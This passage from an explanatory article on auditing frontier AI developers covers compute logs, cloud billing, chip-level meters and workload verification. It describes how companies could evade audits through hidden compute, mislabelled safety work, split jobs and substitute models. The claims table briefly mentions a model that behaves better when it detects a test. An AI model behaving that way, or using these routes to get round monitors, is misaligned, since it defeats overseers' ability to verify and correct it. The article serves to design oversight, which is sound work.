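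The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its chip conversion rates, its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen suggest making the reports part of the company's SB 53 framework at first, then moving them to a channel with heavier penalties for false statements, such as its financial disclosures. Executives and directors who might be liable for a false report would have a reason to investigate their own staff, which could expose cheating leadership didn't know about.

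Finally, an outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat.

An estimate like this assumes that auditors can limit the total compute a company could misreport, even if they don't catch every false entry. Lifland says auditors have to confirm both that the compute they can see went where the company says it did and that there isn't any compute they can't see. As a hypothetical example, if a company could mislabel 3% of its compute without getting caught and keep another 3% out of the log, its published figures could be wrong by as much as 6%.

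An audit with a 6% error could verify some claims but not others. Dean and Larsen discuss capping capabilities work at 15% of a company's compute. If the 6% refers to all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. That would break the cap, but the audit would still have confirmed a real slowdown, because 21% is far below the 66% in their example of a company that hasn't slowed down. In the same example, research with little effect on capabilities takes only 4% of all compute. This is smaller than the possible error, so the audit couldn't show whether a company that wanted to cheat did any such research.

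Dean and Larsen published the proposal quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail. The 6% is an estimate for a proposed system.

### How companies might misreport, and what would catch them

A company could leave some computing jobs out of its log. Auditors can look for the missing compute by comparing the log with other organizations' records of the company's chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use.

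The company could also do the work on computers the auditors don't know about, or have another company do it. Dean and Larsen worry especially about outside compute, partly because its use can grow without anyone explicitly lying. They want each report to state that the company isn't doing this, so that nobody can later call it a misunderstanding. Cloud providers could tell auditors who their large customers are.

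The other main worry is that researchers will mislabel projects as "safety" work. If their budget depends on that label, they will tend to find reasons to use it. Auditors can check the labels by reading the code of a random sample of projects and talking to the people who worked on them.

A company might evade a rule that applies only to large computing jobs by splitting one into smaller pieces. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, examines ways of doing this and concludes that cloud providers could probably detect it.

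A company might also show auditors a safer model than the one it uses. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical signatures of the two models. A company that chooses which documents and employees auditors see can also mislead them without making a false statement. The remedy is to let auditors choose for themselves and compare private documents with public ones, and to give employees a protected way to contact them.

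None of these checks has to succeed every time. If each quarterly audit has a 30% chance of exposing a hidden project, 12 audits over three years have about a 99% chance of exposing it. This assumes that one audit's failure doesn't make the next more likely to fail. If the company can exploit the same weakness in every audit, 12 audits are no better than one. This is the best argument for the independent teams at AAL-4, since two teams with different methods are less likely to have the same blind spot.

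### Checking the hardware

Chips are harder to hide than documents because they are expensive, fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI developers, from ones inspectors could use now to speculative ones.

The most practical way to estimate how much computation a company has used is from the records that cloud providers already keep for billing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates the total by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the fraction of that speed it reached and the number of seconds it ran. For example, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the threshold for a frontier model under SB 53.

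An auditor could compare a cloud provider's billing total with the developer's own log. The provider has less reason than the developer to falsify the total, unless it has invested in the developer or is its parent company, as Google is for Google DeepMind. Bills don't cover chips that the developer owns, and a developer that rents from several providers could hide its total use unless the providers share information.

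It is harder to find out what the chips were doing. Software that uses data on power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But Ansari points out that this was under cooperative conditions, and that nobody has systematically tested such software against a company that disguises its work. Electricity use alone can reveal a large cluster of chips, but not whether the cluster is training a model or simulating the climate.

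A newer method uses the electric current that a chip draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the current with recordings of permitted work, and flags at least 99.9% of the periods in which a chip was doing prohibited training. The method depends on those recordings being genuine, so if the company makes them, auditors still have to trust the company.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data going in and out of an AI cluster so that inspectors can check it later. The design is schematic, and the device would provide evidence of how a company used its chips without showing whether that use was allowed.

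Meters inside the chips would be better evidence, but they are years away. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, not to stop a determined cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Existing security technology isn't fully dependable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers can redirect a connection from a machine that has passed its security check to one they control.

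Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. International nuclear inspections work in a similar way. This standard is reasonable for a company that would suffer badly if caught, but less so for one that needs only a few months of secret work to get far ahead.

Inspectors can visit data centers today, although this takes a lot of labor. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Confirming that a data center is shut down is much easier than confirming that its chips are doing only permitted work.

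Better hardware meters could expose hidden compute, but they couldn't distinguish safety research from capabilities research. Somebody would still have to read the code and question the researchers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute. If the 100 largest jobs used 80% of a company's research compute, inspectors could account for most of it by examining those jobs.

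### What auditors could establish about four claims

The table applies these methods to four things a company might say about its conduct.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who could see it | Deception that could survive | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We ran the reported tests as described | Original logs, test settings and the exact model version; reruns of a random sample | Auditors with access to unreleased models; for a released model, anyone can repeat some tests | Bad results that the company kept out of the logs; a model that behaves better when it detects a test | Mostly, if the company gives access |
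| We don't use this model internally for a stated purpose, such as training its successor | Logs of all internal use; lists of who has access; a full account of the company's compute | Auditors with continuous access; cloud providers see only how much compute the company uses | Use on hidden chips, or through a version sold to customers | Only in part: auditors can confirm that the logs show no such use |
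| Safety research received a stated share of compute | A complete log of jobs, chip conversion rates, an agreed definition of safety research, sample projects and outside bills | Auditors; cloud providers can confirm some totals | Generous labels; work on outside compute | Roughly, at an honest company; not within a few percentage points at one that cheats |
| Our staff are free to speak | All exit and confidentiality agreements; records of complaints and what followed; private interviews with current and former staff whom the auditor chooses | Auditors, regulators and courts; employees know their own treatment | Spoken threats, stalled careers and fear that nobody admits to | Yes for the contracts; only in part for the fear |

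A company can support the claim about its tests with the logs those tests left behind. The claim about internal use is much harder to establish because the company would have to show that something never happened. Lifland explains that auditors would have to confirm that no internal job runs the restricted model and that all compute is accounted for. They would also have to check that the company isn't doing the same research with a model it sells to the public or with another company's model. A complete record of one cluster of chips would not reveal forbidden work on another.

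A narrower promise would be easier to check. A company could say that no model changes its training code without a human expert's approval. Auditors could sample changes from the code repository and look for the approvals. They couldn't tell how carefully the expert had read each change, but they wouldn't need to account for every chip.

Checking the claim about staff requires no new technology. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticizing the company, and an auditor who asked for the standard paperwork could have found this out in a day. Interviews would be less conclusive, since a frightened employee may not trust an auditor the company invited in. Auditors would learn more from former employees, if the company released them from any agreement that stopped them from talking.

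### Costs, secrets and the shortage of auditors

Cost is the weakest objection. A year of AAL-3 auditing, at $5 million, would cost about as much as Anthropic spent on 65 minutes of compute in the third quarter of 2026, when it was spending about $4.6 million an hour. The expense would matter more to a small developer, which is one reason to reserve the higher levels for companies whose models pose greater risks.

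Delay is a more serious problem. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that major models come out roughly every 110 days, and that model audits can delay releases and require scarce specialists. An AAL-2 audit that took four months could finish after the company had replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues would therefore audit slowly changing things, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year, review major events when they happen, and use automated monitoring for what changes daily. Gomez and colleagues likewise find that governance audits cost less, go out of date more slowly and cause less disruption than model audits.

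Companies also fear that auditors will leak their methods, especially auditors who work for several rivals. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to accountants, security testers and potential buyers. During a merger, for example, a "clean team" can study confidential files while staying out of business decisions the files might influence. AI auditors could work the same way, with each seeing only some of the confidential information.

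Technology might eventually let auditors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this using protected areas on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes the argument of skeptics of an international slowdown that countries won't accept monitoring that exposes their secrets, and that the methods that protect secrets couldn't yet withstand attacks by a hostile government. This problem is less severe for a company and an auditor in the same country, because the company can sue an auditor who leaks but can't sue a foreign intelligence service.

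Secrets can be stolen even from honest auditors, as METR's near-misses showed. Gomez and colleagues suggest a compromise that would expose fewer secrets, in which an internal chief auditor, who reports to the board, works with outside specialists and controls how much each of them sees. But a company's own employee is a poor safeguard against deception by its leaders, and Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to reassure outsiders by itself. Internal audit would be more useful for finding mistakes and preserving records that an outside auditor could examine later.

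The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. An auditor needs to understand AI, security and management, and many people with that knowledge own shares in the companies they would audit. Excluding them may leave auditing firms with too few experts, but including them gives the public reason to doubt the results. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and use recent employees only as specialists on narrow technical questions. They would also train academic researchers, create an accreditation system and set up a body to inspect the auditors' work.

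These plans are sensible, but they take time, and auditors' experience matters most when a company is cheating. A newly trained auditor can use a checklist to find a missing approval, but noticing that logs are suspiciously tidy probably takes someone who has run large training jobs. Frontier developers pay such people very well to run those jobs rather than audit them.

Auditors also need an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may go easy on a client to keep its business, even if the fee for the current audit is fixed. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. Under the Illinois law, companies will still choose their own auditors.
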